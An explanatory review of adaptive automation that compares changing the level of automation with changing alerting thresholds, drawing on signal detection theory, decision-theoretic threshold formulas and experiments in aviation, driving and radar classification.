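# Adaptive automation: changing the level of automation versus changing the alerting threshold

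## Two things a designer can vary: who does the task and when an alert sounds

Adaptive automation is machine assistance that changes during use to suit the situation. Engineers first proposed it for aircraft cockpits in the 1970s, and researchers have since tried it in air traffic control, industrial process control and the supervision of drones. Most have studied shifting part of the work between the person and the machine. But a designer can also leave the work with the person and change how readily the machine raises an alert.

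In a car with a collision warning system, sensors detect an object ahead and software estimates the chance of a crash. The designer chooses how high that estimate must be before a warning sounds. With a low threshold, the driver hears about most real dangers early but also gets many false alarms. Raising the threshold makes warnings fewer and more often correct, but some come late or not at all. The driver does the braking at either setting. The designer could instead have the car brake by itself, which would change the driver's job to supervising the automatic braking.

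A designer can change the *alerting threshold*, which is the strength of evidence at which a system issues an alert. A designer can also change the *level of automation*, which is how much of a task the machine does, from providing information to acting without human approval. Letting a car brake by itself, for example, raises the level of automation. The two choices are separate, although an automatic brake also needs a threshold at which to act.

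### How much the machine does

The best-known scale of automation began under water. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could jointly control remote undersea vehicles, and later writers credit them with a scale of ten steps. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version, which comes to this:

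1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the possible actions.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own rules determine whether the person hears of it.
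10. It does everything and takes no account of the person.

Up to step 5, nothing happens unless the person acts, while from step 6 onwards the machine goes ahead if the person does nothing. A car that flashes the word "brake" is at step 4, and one that brakes and then displays a message is at step 7. Inagaki puts the collision-avoidance system of airliners at step 4. When it tells the pilots to climb, they have five seconds to begin, but they may disregard the advice if they are certain it is wrong.

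A single number describes a whole task only crudely, however. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the car, these would be sensing, estimating the chance of a crash, choosing between braking and steering, and applying the brakes. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a United States Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles. Its designers automated the first three stages to a fairly high level but kept automation of the last stage low, so that a person controls the execution.

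Alerts belong mainly to the second stage, analysis, because the machine gives an alert when it has classed the evidence as an event. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) cites a division of alerting systems into signal detectors, hazard detectors and hazard resolvers. A resolver, such as the airliner's "climb" alert, extends into the third stage because it recommends an action as well as announcing a danger. None of the three types carries out the action. So adding an alert to a car that had none raises the level of automation a little. Moving that alert's threshold afterwards doesn't change the level, because the machine does the same job at the same stages and only the evidence it needs has changed.

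Some researchers distrust these scales. Feigh and colleagues object that a level specifies who performs a function but not who is responsible for the result or who has the authority to change course. They also cite Miller and Parasuraman's argument that some systems have no single place on the scale. Jamieson and Skraaning go further, agreeing with a critic that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The levels and stages remain useful for describing what a designer changed, but whether they predict how people will behave is an empirical question.

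### How much evidence an alert needs

*Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) describes how an alerting tool calculates the probability that something is a target and prompts the user if that probability exceeds a threshold. The user then makes the final decision. An alert is a *hit* if there is a target and a *false alarm* if there isn't. The absence of an alert is a *miss* if there is a target and a *correct rejection* if there isn't.

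A detector's quality, called *discrimination* or d-prime, is how well it separates events from non-events, wherever the threshold lies. Suppose a car's software gives each object a danger score, and the scores of real hazards and harmless objects form two bell curves of equal width, with peaks two standard deviations apart (a d-prime of 2). With the threshold halfway between the peaks, the car warns of 84 per cent of the hazards and 16 per cent of the harmless objects. If the designer lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, the car catches 98 per cent of the hazards but also warns of half the harmless objects. If the designer instead sets it one standard deviation above the midpoint, false alarms fall to about 2 per cent, but the car misses half the hazards. Moving the threshold improves one figure but worsens the other, whereas a better sensor can improve both. With the peaks three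 standard deviations apart, the halfway threshold catches 93 per cent of the hazards and gives false alarms on 7 per cent of the harmless objects.

Drivers don't see these rates, but they learn from experience how often a warning is right. This proportion, the *positive predictive value*, depends on how common hazards are. If one object in a thousand is a real hazard, about one in 190 warnings from the detector with a d-prime of 2 and a halfway threshold will be right.

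Choosing the threshold as if the tool worked alone would therefore be a mistake. Gadala and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a collision alert that has only two settings, one sensitive and one sparing. A designer might give novices the sensitive setting, because they miss signs of danger, and experts the sparing one, because needless warnings would tire them or teach them to ignore real ones. Another designer might do the opposite, because experts easily disregard false alarms while a startled novice brakes hard in traffic. Both arguments rest on effects that researchers have documented. Which effect is larger depends on the drivers, the roads and the weather, and Gadala and colleagues conclude that only trials of the particular tool with its own users can show which setting suits whom.

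### Who makes the change, and on what signal

The level of automation and the alerting threshold can both change during use, and either the machine or the person can change them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses *adaptive* for automation that changes automatically and *adaptable* for automation that a person changes in real time. Feigh and colleagues cover both under "adaptive systems", but the distinction is worth keeping, and it applies to thresholds as well as levels.

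| What changes | The system changes it (adaptive) | The user changes it (adaptable) |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for US Army helicopter pilots | Airliner navigation, which pilots hand to the autopilot and take back |
| Alerting threshold | Airliner fire bell, which stays silent during part of the takeoff | Hologic's breast-screening software, with nine combinations of settings |

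The helicopter aid adjusts its help to the mission context, and according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo it passed both simulator and flight tests. Airline pilots reallocate tasks themselves. According to Inagaki, on a normal flight they usually handle lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff, may hand vertical navigation to the automation during the climb, often hand over both during cruise, and may take one back during descent. Users of Hologic's tool, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms, can choose how sensitive it is to tiny calcium deposits and to masses.

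The fire bell fits its cell only loosely. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the bell does not ring until the aircraft has reached a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a certain time, such as 25 seconds, has passed since the aircraft reached the speed at which the crew commits to flying. This is true even if the sensors have detected the fire beyond doubt. In effect, the designers have set the threshold so high, for less than half a minute, that no evidence can cross it. Systems that raise and lower their own thresholds gradually are rarer.

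An adaptive system needs a *trigger*, the measurement or event that makes it change. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list five kinds:

- **Critical events.** The start of a weapon-delivery manoeuvre, for instance, switches on all of an aircraft's defences. Designers can tie such rules closely to tactics, but the rules take no account of how the operator is coping.
- **Operator performance.** Automation comes on when the operator's results fall below a set standard. This responds to the individual, but slowly, because a reliable measure of performance takes from tens of seconds to many minutes.
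- **Physiological signals.** Brain activity, heart rate or pupil size stand in for mental workload. They change faster than performance does, though in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that the sensors would survive rugged field use.
- **Models of the operator.** The system predicts when a person will be overloaded. A model of the average operator will be wrong about anyone who is not average.
- **Hybrids** of these.

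Feigh and colleagues add the state of the machine, the surroundings, the task, and the time or place as possible triggers, as when a car's map zooms in at low speed in a city. They point out that designers have thought much more about what should switch help on than about what should switch it off, although unexpected autopilot disconnections have caused accidents. The triggers in both lists could change alerting thresholds as well as levels of automation. For example, a system could raise the threshold for minor warnings when it detects signs of high workload. Feigh and colleagues imagine a system that holds back every interruption except the most essential alerts while a pilot is landing with an engine on fire.

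An adaptive system, which changes by itself, can surprise its user. The aviation researchers Billings and Woods warned in 1994 that pilots might be unable to predict what such a system would do. An adaptable system, which the user changes, is less surprising but gives the user one more thing to manage, possibly at the busiest moment.

### What goes wrong when the help is fixed

Both approaches address problems that appeared as automation spread. One of these is overload, because automation often adds work when people already have too much. For example, when air traffic control changes the runway in the last minutes of a descent, the crew has to reprogram the flight computer while it should be flying the approach.

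Another problem is *complacency*, insufficient checking of automation that usually works. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people matched friendly units to enemy targets using an imperfect decision aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, the accuracy of their choices dropped sharply. The drop was larger with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time than with one that was right 60 per cent of the time, which gave people more reason to check it.

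People who only monitor may also lose *situation awareness*, the knowledge of what is happening and what will happen next, and so take longer to notice and understand a fault. The early evidence on this was mixed. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports three experiments by Kibbe and Wilson in which people remembered as much of a simulated electronic-warfare display with automation as without it. People can also lose skill at a task they don't practice. This is one argument for automating a task only at busy times, since the person still does it by hand the rest of the day.

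Ignored alarms are the problem most closely tied to thresholds. Obermayer (2000) listed long-standing complaints about computer alerts, including that there are too many and that false ones produce a "cry-wolf" effect. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest trace of smoke. It goes off so often that the household stops responding and ignores more real fires than it would with a less sensitive alarm.

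Handing a task back to the person can preserve their skill and involvement. Changing the alerting threshold cannot do this, because the person never gave the task up. A better threshold deals with false alarms directly. A designer could try either change to reduce overload.

### From adaptive aiding to the present

The idea of changing who does a task grew out of problems with fixed assignments. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, and designers used such lists to assign each function permanently to one or the other. In 1974 William Rouse and others at the University of Illinois began a project for the US Air Force on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. By Rouse's later account, which Inagaki quotes, the team at first cared mainly about making the technology work. Then they found situations in which the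 pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. The lists did not help, because either the pilot or the computer could have done the task acceptably. The team asked why a task should be permanently assigned to one of them, which led to the idea of letting the allocation change in flight.

Rouse published the idea in 1976 and 1977, and in 1988 set out criteria for what he called *adaptive aiding*, which are reproduced in Prinzel's *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (2003). Aid should increase when the demands of the task would otherwise push human performance below an acceptable level. Rouse also thought that the aid would probably have to start the change itself, since an overloaded person is badly placed to ask for help. When Rouse's group described the concept to pilots in 1974 and 1975, the reactions ranged from careful warnings to "outright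 ridicule". By 1987 pilots were positive but still conservative. The US military continued the work in the Pilot's Associate programme, but in 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the benefits in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit.

Rouse's criteria concern how much aid the machine gives, as does most later work. Gadala and colleagues remarked in 2021 that several studies of adjustable automation vary the tasks the machine performs rather than its alerting thresholds. The remark introduces their own experiment on thresholds and is not a count of the literature. But Feigh and colleagues had similarly found nine years earlier that previous accounts of adaptive systems dealt mainly with how functions are divided between person and machine. Many designers of alerting tools have assumed that each tool has a single ideal threshold, which would leave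 no reason to change it once the tool is in use.

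## What probability and decision theory say about each choice

An alerting tool has one ideal threshold as long as the frequency of events and the consequences of mistakes don't change. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics behind the two bell curves of danger scores, gives a formula for it. If either condition changes, the formula shows how far the threshold should move. Decision theorists have applied much the same reasoning to the level of automation, to work out when a machine should act rather than just advise.

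### The best threshold for a detector working alone

Suppose a detector has given an object a danger score. We interpret the score using the *likelihood ratio*, written β (beta), which is how much more often the score occurs among real events than among non-events. If the scores of events and non-events form two bell curves of equal width, the ratio is 1 halfway between them, because a score there is equally typical of both. The ratio rises with the score, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on β.

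Whether an alert is worth giving also depends on how common events are and what each outcome is worth. Let p be the probability of an event before the detector has looked, and let V be the value of each of the four outcomes, with CR standing for a correct rejection and FA for a false alarm. An alert pays if

p × (chance of this score if there is an event) × (V_hit − V_miss)

is greater than

(1 − p) × (chance of this score if there is no event) × (V_CR − V_FA).

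The first expression is the expected gain from catching an event that silence would have missed. The second is the expected loss from a false alarm where silence would have been right. Dividing the first chance by the second gives β, so an alert pays whenever β is above

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (V_CR − V_FA) / (V_hit − V_miss).

*User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, gives an optimal threshold with two factors. The first is the odds against an event, so rarer events require stronger evidence. The second is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss, so the threshold rises as false alarms become more harmful and falls as misses do.

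Botzer and colleagues apply the formula to a simulated factory inspection in which 15 per cent of the products are faulty. Correct decisions earn nothing, a miss loses 120 points and a false alarm loses 50. The odds against a fault are 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, and the ratio of the false-alarm penalty to the miss penalty is 50/120, or 0.42, which makes β* about 2.4. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm, which is zero at the halfway point and about 0.9 here. Because faults are rare, the inspector should require more evidence than the halfway point provides before calling a product faulty, even though a miss loses more than twice as many points as a false alarm. If the penalties are swapped, the ratio becomes 2.4, β* rises to 13.6 and ln β* rises to about 2.6.

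For 1,000 products and a detector with a d-prime of 2, the settings work out roughly as follows:

| Threshold (ln β) | Faulty products missed | Good products rejected | Total cost if a miss costs 120 and a false alarm 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 and a false alarm 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halfway) | 24 | 135 | 9,600 | 17,400 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 65 | 8,400 | 9,900 |
| 2.6 | 93 | 9 | 11,600 | 5,700 |

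Each calculated threshold does the least harm when misses and false alarms are as harmful as the calculation assumed. When misses are very harmful, using the strict threshold does more harm than ignoring the formula and setting the threshold halfway.

Some simpler rules use only one of the two factors. An inspector who wants as many correct decisions as possible, whatever the mistakes cost, would drop the second factor and set ln β at 1.7 under both sets of costs. Laplace's rule drops the first factor by treating events and non-events as equally likely. When misses are expensive, it sets ln β at −0.9, which is so low that the detector would reject many good products. The two factors can also cancel. If one object in a thousand on the road is a hazard, and missing it costs a thousand times as much as a needless warning, β* is almost exactly 1.

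The threshold may need to change during use because p and the costs in the formula can change. Botzer and colleagues mention a cook who wants a less sensitive smoke alarm while making a stir-fry, and a quality-control team that wants a more sensitive inspection after damaged goods have reached customers. In children's intensive care, normal heart rates vary with age, so a single alarm limit may produce too many alarms for some patients.

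### How often an alert is right

The person who hears an alert needs to know how likely it is to be true. Bayes' rule gives this positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × p) / (hit rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)).

If 1 per cent of 10,000 cases are events, a detector that catches 95 per cent of events and gives false alarms on 5 per cent of non-events will produce 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones. About 16 per cent of its alerts will be right. With a stricter threshold, the same detector catches 83 per cent of events and gives false alarms on 1 per cent of non-events. It then produces 83 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 46 per cent are right. The detector discriminates equally well at both settings, with a d-prime of roughly 3.3.

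Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Engineers had built alarms with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would precede one. Air traffic controllers have the same problem. In some systems that warn them of converging aircraft, well over half the alarms may be false, according to work by Krois that Wickens and Colcombe (2007) cite in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*.

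How low can the predictive value fall before a sensible person stops responding? Someone who has no information except the alert should act on it if

(predictive value) × (V_hit − V_miss) > (1 − predictive value) × (V_CR − V_FA).

If a miss carries a loss of 120 and a needless response a loss of 50, responding is worthwhile when more than 29 per cent of alerts are right. The sensitive setting gives 590 alerts, of which only 95 are right, so this person should ignore them all. The strict setting catches fewer events, but 83 of its 182 alerts are right, so the person should answer every alert and will respond to all 83 events.

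The sensitive setting becomes the better choice if a miss is a thousand times as bad as a needless response. Responding is then worthwhile even when only one alert in 500 is correct, so people should respond at both settings, and they will catch twelve more events with the sensitive one.

Real users reduce their responses gradually rather than switching from answering every alert to answering none at a calculated point. In an experiment by Getty and others that Botzer and colleagues cite, people responded more slowly and less often when the predictive value was low. For the strict setting to save more events than the sensitive one, people must answer its alerts at least 1.15 times as often (95 divided by 83). For example, answering 60 per cent of the sensitive setting's alerts would save 57 events, while answering 80 per cent of the strict setting's alerts would save 66.

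### Tuning the alarm and the person together

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, included the operator in their calculation. They considered automated factories, airliner cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts an operator, who then looks at the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. They modelled the operator and the alarm as two detectors that receive noisy, partly correlated views of the same process. The operator's check therefore adds some new information, but less than a fully independent check would.

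Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not produce the best joint performance by the operator and the alarm. Joint performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the operator's way of monitoring, and they concluded that designers could make large gains by setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload. Wickens and Colcombe report that the analysis also showed that an operator with an alarm may outperform one without only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

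The better alerting threshold depends partly on how many alerts the operator has time to check. Suppose, for illustration, that checking an alert always reveals whether it is true, but the operator has time for only 200 checks in those 10,000 cases. At the strict setting, the operator can check all 182 alerts and finds 83 events. At the sensitive setting, the operator checks about a third of the 590 alerts and finds 32. With time to check all 590, the operator would find 95. The sensitive setting becomes better when the operator has time for more than about 515 checks. If the operator's spare time varies during a shift, no fixed threshold is best throughout, and a system that raised its threshold in busy periods could in principle do better.

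Missed events also affect behaviour. Meyer separates *compliance*, responding when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, trusting that all is well when it is silent. False alarms weaken compliance, and misses weaken reliance. An operator who knows that the alarm often misses events must keep checking the raw data, which takes time from other work. A strict threshold therefore takes attention during quiet periods, while a sensitive one takes it through interruptions. Wickens and Colcombe note that these effects oppose each other, and suggest this is why earlier experiments gave unclear answers about how thresholds affect a person's other tasks.

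Even with a perfect sensor, some collision warnings would be needless. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on forward collision warnings, Jones points out that an early alert can also prove unnecessary because the hazard disappears without any action by the driver.

### What a user would need to know to set a threshold

The best alerting threshold can depend on a user's workload and priorities, which is a reason to let users set it themselves. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that this helps only if users have the relevant information and can turn it into a correct setting. They note that the information is difficult to collect and that the right threshold is difficult to work out, especially because users react strongly to false alarms. They conclude that users often cannot identify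 the best setting and so are unlikely to choose an adequate one.

According to the formula for β*, the user must know how common events are, how bad each kind of mistake is, and how the hit and false-alarm rates change as the threshold moves. Users learn about false alarms from experience more easily than they learn about misses. If 1 per cent of 1,000 cases are events, the sensitive detector described above gives about 50 false alarms and the strict one about 10, a difference that any user will notice. But there are only about ten events. The sensitive detector has a 60 per cent chance of catching all ten, and even the strict one has a 16 per cent chance. A user could easily make the alarm stricter, notice fewer false alarms, and see no sign for a long time that it now misses more than three times as many events. Misses are even harder to learn from if nobody finds out about them.

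Designers can supply some of the missing figures. Botzer and colleagues distinguish a detector's *diagnostic values*, its hit and false-alarm rates, from its *predictive values*, the chance that an alert is right and the chance that silence is right. Manufacturers can easily state the diagnostic values because they don't depend on how common events are. But a person deciding whether to act on an alert needs the predictive values, which require an estimate of p where the tool is used. In Botzer and colleagues' experiments, people who saw predictive values set better thresholds, though still imperfect ones.

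An adaptive threshold avoids part of the problem, because a machine can keep counting events and alerts far longer than a person can. But it can't directly measure how bad a miss or an interruption is for the person using it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) think in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that it is almost impossible to satisfy all drivers with a single alarm threshold, because drivers differ in skill and in how they see risk.

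### When a machine should act without being asked

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), Sheridan and Parasuraman use the same arithmetic to give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The designer calculates the expected value of each option from its probabilities of a miss and a false alarm, together with the probability of a failure and the value of each outcome, which are the same for both. The designer then chooses the option with the higher expected value.

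Whether a person or the machine should do the job depends on where the machine's threshold is set. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 100 events, suppose a person catches 80 per cent of the events and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of the other cases. If each miss is a loss of 120 and each false alarm a loss of 50, the person's total loss is 12,300. The machine's is about 25,400 at its sensitive setting and about 7,000 at its strict setting. A designer who compares a person with a badly set machine may therefore give the job to the wrong one.

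Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether a machine may take control from a person during use without permission. They start with a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. The car's computer first classifies the traffic situation as safe or unsafe. If it judges the situation unsafe, it checks whether the driver is already braking, and it gives a warning or applies emergency braking automatically only if the driver is not.

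Both judgements can be wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two kinds of error are statistically independent, and that the computer can always issue a warning or apply the brakes when it means to. When the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing, the chances of preventing an accident are then:

- **With a warning:** (chance that the computer recognises the danger) × (chance that it recognises the driver's inaction) × (chance that the driver responds to the warning).
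- **With automatic braking:** (chance that the computer recognises the danger) × (chance that it recognises the driver's inaction).

Automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning because it does not depend on the driver's response. Suppose the three chances are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, which are hypothetical figures. The warning then prevents 75 per cent of these accidents and the automatic brake 94 per cent. The advantage would disappear only if every driver responded correctly to every warning. However, the model overstates the brake's benefit because it counts an accident as prevented whenever the computer brakes for a real danger, while a real car may brake and still hit the vehicle ahead.

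False interventions are equally likely with either kind of help, because the same two judgements produce them, but their consequences differ. A needless warning annoys drivers and makes them distrust the system, while needless emergency braking on a clear road may cause a rear-end collision. The computer could make fewer of these errors by waiting for more evidence. Waiting suits automatic braking better than warnings, because a driver needs time to react to a warning. Raising the level of automation can therefore change which threshold is practical.

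The other example is a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer must first infer what the driver intends, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check the traffic. It can give a warning or resist the manoeuvre with soft or hard protection. *Soft protection* stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can overcome it by pushing harder. *Hard protection* ignores the driver's steering for a while. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, because warnings and soft protection work only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre. It is also the worst option when the computer misjudges the traffic, because it blocks a lane change that would have been safe.

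The order changes when the computer is wrong about what the driver intends. A warning against a lane change that the driver never intended is a nuisance, but a stiffened steering wheel may go unnoticed if no sound announces it, because a driver who isn't steering doesn't feel it. Such errors are also more likely than in the braking example, because a car can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal but can only infer that the driver is about to turn the wheel.

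### The case for leaving the person in charge

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machine-initiated control may be indispensable where safety is a major concern. Many engineers hold that the human must have final authority over automation, and a machine that takes control unasked breaks this rule. The law can support the same rule. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, in the version Inagaki and Sheridan quote, obliges drivers to keep their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". They argue that authority is of little use to someone who has not noticed the danger or has no time to respond. It also seems to them unwise to blame a driver for an accident that left no time to react, merely because the driver formally had all the authority.

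Their equations show only that acting prevents more accidents than warning does when the danger is real. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the harm from false interventions but never weigh it against the accidents prevented, so the model cannot show how likely the danger should be before the computer acts.

Drivers seem to accept some takeovers more readily than others. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, in which the computer never made an error, drivers accepted automatic braking well. They did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose combining machine-initiated control with an override, as soft protection does.

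It is also unclear how much control a person has when a designer formally leaves the decision to them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a measure based on information theory:

human responsibility = (uncertainty about the final action once we know everything the machine sensed, concluded and chose) / (uncertainty about the final action without that knowledge).

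The measure is 0 if the machine's output fully determines what happens and 1 if it has no effect. Suppose a machine recommends action in half of all cases. If a person follows its recommendations 90 per cent of the time, whether the machine recommends acting or not, the person's share is 0.47. At 99 per cent, the share falls to 0.08. Douer and Meyer apply the model to weapon systems that pick out targets for an operator, and find that the human share is often low even when the operator has major functions. They regard policies that simply require a "human in the loop" as misleading.

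This weakens the claim that a low level of automation keeps a person in control. A driver or operator who has no independent information and does whatever the alert recommends decides little. But the measure is an average over all cases, so a person who overrules the machine once in a hundred times, and is right each time, scores low. It also counts any departure from the machine's advice as a human contribution, even a careless slip.

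### Why a takeover needs a threshold too

Adding the cost of false interventions turns the comparison between warning and acting into a rule. The following example is invented. A car's computer puts the chance that a danger is real at q, and a crash would cost L. Automatic braking would avert the crash with probability a. A driver who hears a warning would avert it with probability h. If the danger is not real, braking costs c and a warning costs w. The expected losses are:

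- **If the car brakes:** q × L × (1 − a) + (1 − q) × c.
- **If the car warns:** q × L × (1 − h) + (1 − q) × w.

Braking is therefore better when

q × L × (a − h) > (1 − q) × (c − w).

With L at 1,000, a at 0.95, c at 20 and w at 1, the car should brake whenever q is above 0.05 if the driver would avert 60 per cent of crashes after a warning. If the driver would avert 90 per cent, the car should wait until q is above 0.28. The threshold for taking over therefore rises with the driver's ability to avert a crash. If h were as high as a, the car should never take over, because c exceeds w and braking would avert no more crashes than a warning.

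The inequality has the same form as the rule for alerts. The extra cost of a needless intervention, c − w, replaces the cost of a false alarm, and the extra benefit of intervening, L × (a − h), replaces the benefit of a hit. A system that switches functions between person and machine therefore needs a threshold too, and its designer faces the same trade-off between acting too readily and acting too late.

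One system can have several such thresholds. Suppose drivers would avert half of the crashes without a warning, h is 0.6, and the other figures are as before. The car should then stay silent when q is below 0.01, warn when q is between 0.01 and 0.05, and brake when q is above 0.05. The level of automation rises at each threshold as the evidence grows.

In this example, a trigger could be a camera that detects when the driver looks away from the road. Detecting this lowers the estimate of h, which lowers the threshold at which the car should brake, but it doesn't change q, the probability of danger ahead. However, the calculation treats h as a fixed property of the driver. If drivers pay less attention because they know the car will brake, h falls, and a rule that responds to h will make the car intervene even more readily.

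Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), use guaranteed safety as their criterion instead of expected cost. They observe that if a car detects an inattentive driver early, a slight alert may be enough, but if the driver does not respond, the car must brake. They want to establish at the design stage which actions a machine needs to guarantee safety. Their method begins with ACT-R, a computer simulation of human perception and decision-making, and reduces its behaviour to a model with a limited number of states. They then treat driving as a game in which the machine makes some of the moves and the modelled human and the surroundings make the rest. Software searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the human and the surroundings do. If it finds none, the designer must either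 give the machine a more detailed model of the person or allow it to do more.

This kind of guarantee covers the worst case as well as the average, but only for behaviour that the simplified human model includes. It does not establish whether the simulated driver's lapses resemble those of real drivers. The team tested the method on one simplified driving scenario and had not yet applied the step that refines the human model when a strategy fails.

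### Sending cases to a person according to workload

A machine can also refer a decision to a person. A threshold then determines who decides each case, and the best threshold depends on how busy the person is. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) worked out the best policy for a machine that receives a batch of cases, such as radar objects that are each either hostile or not. The machine can classify a case itself or refer it to an operator, who makes the final decision. The operator becomes less accurate as the machine refers more cases.

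For every case the machine calculates p, this time the probability that the object is hostile given what its sensors show. It then compares two expected costs. In the experiment by Kaza and colleagues, calling a harmless object hostile cost 8 points, missing a hostile one cost 12, and a referral was free:

- **If the machine decides:** 12 × p or 8 × (1 − p), whichever is smaller.
- **If the operator decides:** 8 × (1 − p) × (operator's false-alarm rate) + 12 × p × (operator's miss rate).

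The *referral index* is the machine's expected loss minus the operator's, or how much the team can expect to gain by asking the operator. People in the experiment would have a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent and a miss rate of 13 per cent if they followed their instructions perfectly. With an operator who has those rates, a referral at p = 0.4, where the machine is least able to decide, reduces the expected loss from 4.8 points to about 0.8. At p = 0.05 the reduction is less than 0.2 points. At p = 0.01 the index is negative, because the operator is more likely than the machine to make a mistake about an object that is almost certainly harmless.

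If a heavy load raises the operator's false-alarm rate to 20 per cent and the miss rate to 30 per cent (invented figures), the saving at p = 0.4 falls to 2.4 points, and a referral at p = 0.05 does harm. A busy operator should therefore receive only the most doubtful cases. Kaza and colleagues prove that, for any given number of referrals, it is best to refer the cases with the highest indices. The machine tries each possible number of referrals, recalculates the indices with the operator's error rates at that load, and keeps the number with the largest total saving. The lowest index among the referred cases is then the cut-off.

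The proof uses only the operator's hit and false-alarm rates at each load, not a theory of how the operator thinks. But it assumes that the operator judges each referred case without seeing the machine's evidence or inferring anything from the machine's uncertainty.

Because a workload that keeps changing may itself tire people, Kaza and colleagues also considered a policy that always refers the same number of cases but chooses them by their indices. In simulations of 25 situations, with 2,000 batches of 20 cases in each, it did almost as well as the fully flexible policy. In every situation, the flexible policy's costs were at least 15 per cent lower than those of a policy that referred a fixed number of cases at random. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right cases rather than from varying the operator's load, though Kaza and colleagues expect varying the load to help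 more where the ideal load varies more.

They then tested the policy on people. Participants had two minutes to classify objects on a simulated radar screen by following a decision tree. Data from 18 people provided the error rates at loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. Another 14 people completed 12 rounds under the flexible policy and 12 under random referral. The flexible policy led to significantly lower costs (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

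However, random referral is easy to beat, and the experiment did not include the fixed-load policy that had done so well in the simulations. Everyone worked on cases from the same 12 batches, so the tiny p-value is stronger evidence of consistency between people than of how the policy would do on other batches. The measured effect of workload is also uncertain. When participants ran out of time, the software classified the remaining objects roughly at random, so part of the decline at high loads reflects unfinished work rather than worse judgement. Kaza and colleagues also excluded anyone who completed less than 55 per cent of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. If those ten coped worst with a heavy load, the machine's estimates of how much an operator can handle were too high.

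## Experiments in which the system changes the level of automation

A fixed, high level of automation usually gives good results while the machine works. Adaptive automation gives up some of that benefit because the person sometimes does part of the work by hand. This is worthwhile only if people then cope better when the machine fails or demands suddenly rise.

### What a high level costs when the machine fails

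In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two levels of automation. Within each experiment they ranked the levels from least to most automated and measured how closely this order matched the order of the results. A value of 1 would mean that results always improved with more automation, and −1 that they always got worse. The average value for performance was 0.51 while the automation worked, but −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness also tended to be worse at higher levels (−0.29). Researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

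The trade-off was largest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Six of the experiments compared levels on either side of that boundary. Their averages were 0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 after a breakdown, though only two of the six had results for a breakdown. If the boundary is real, it is a reason to change thresholds rather than raise levels, because changing a threshold leaves the choice of action with the person.

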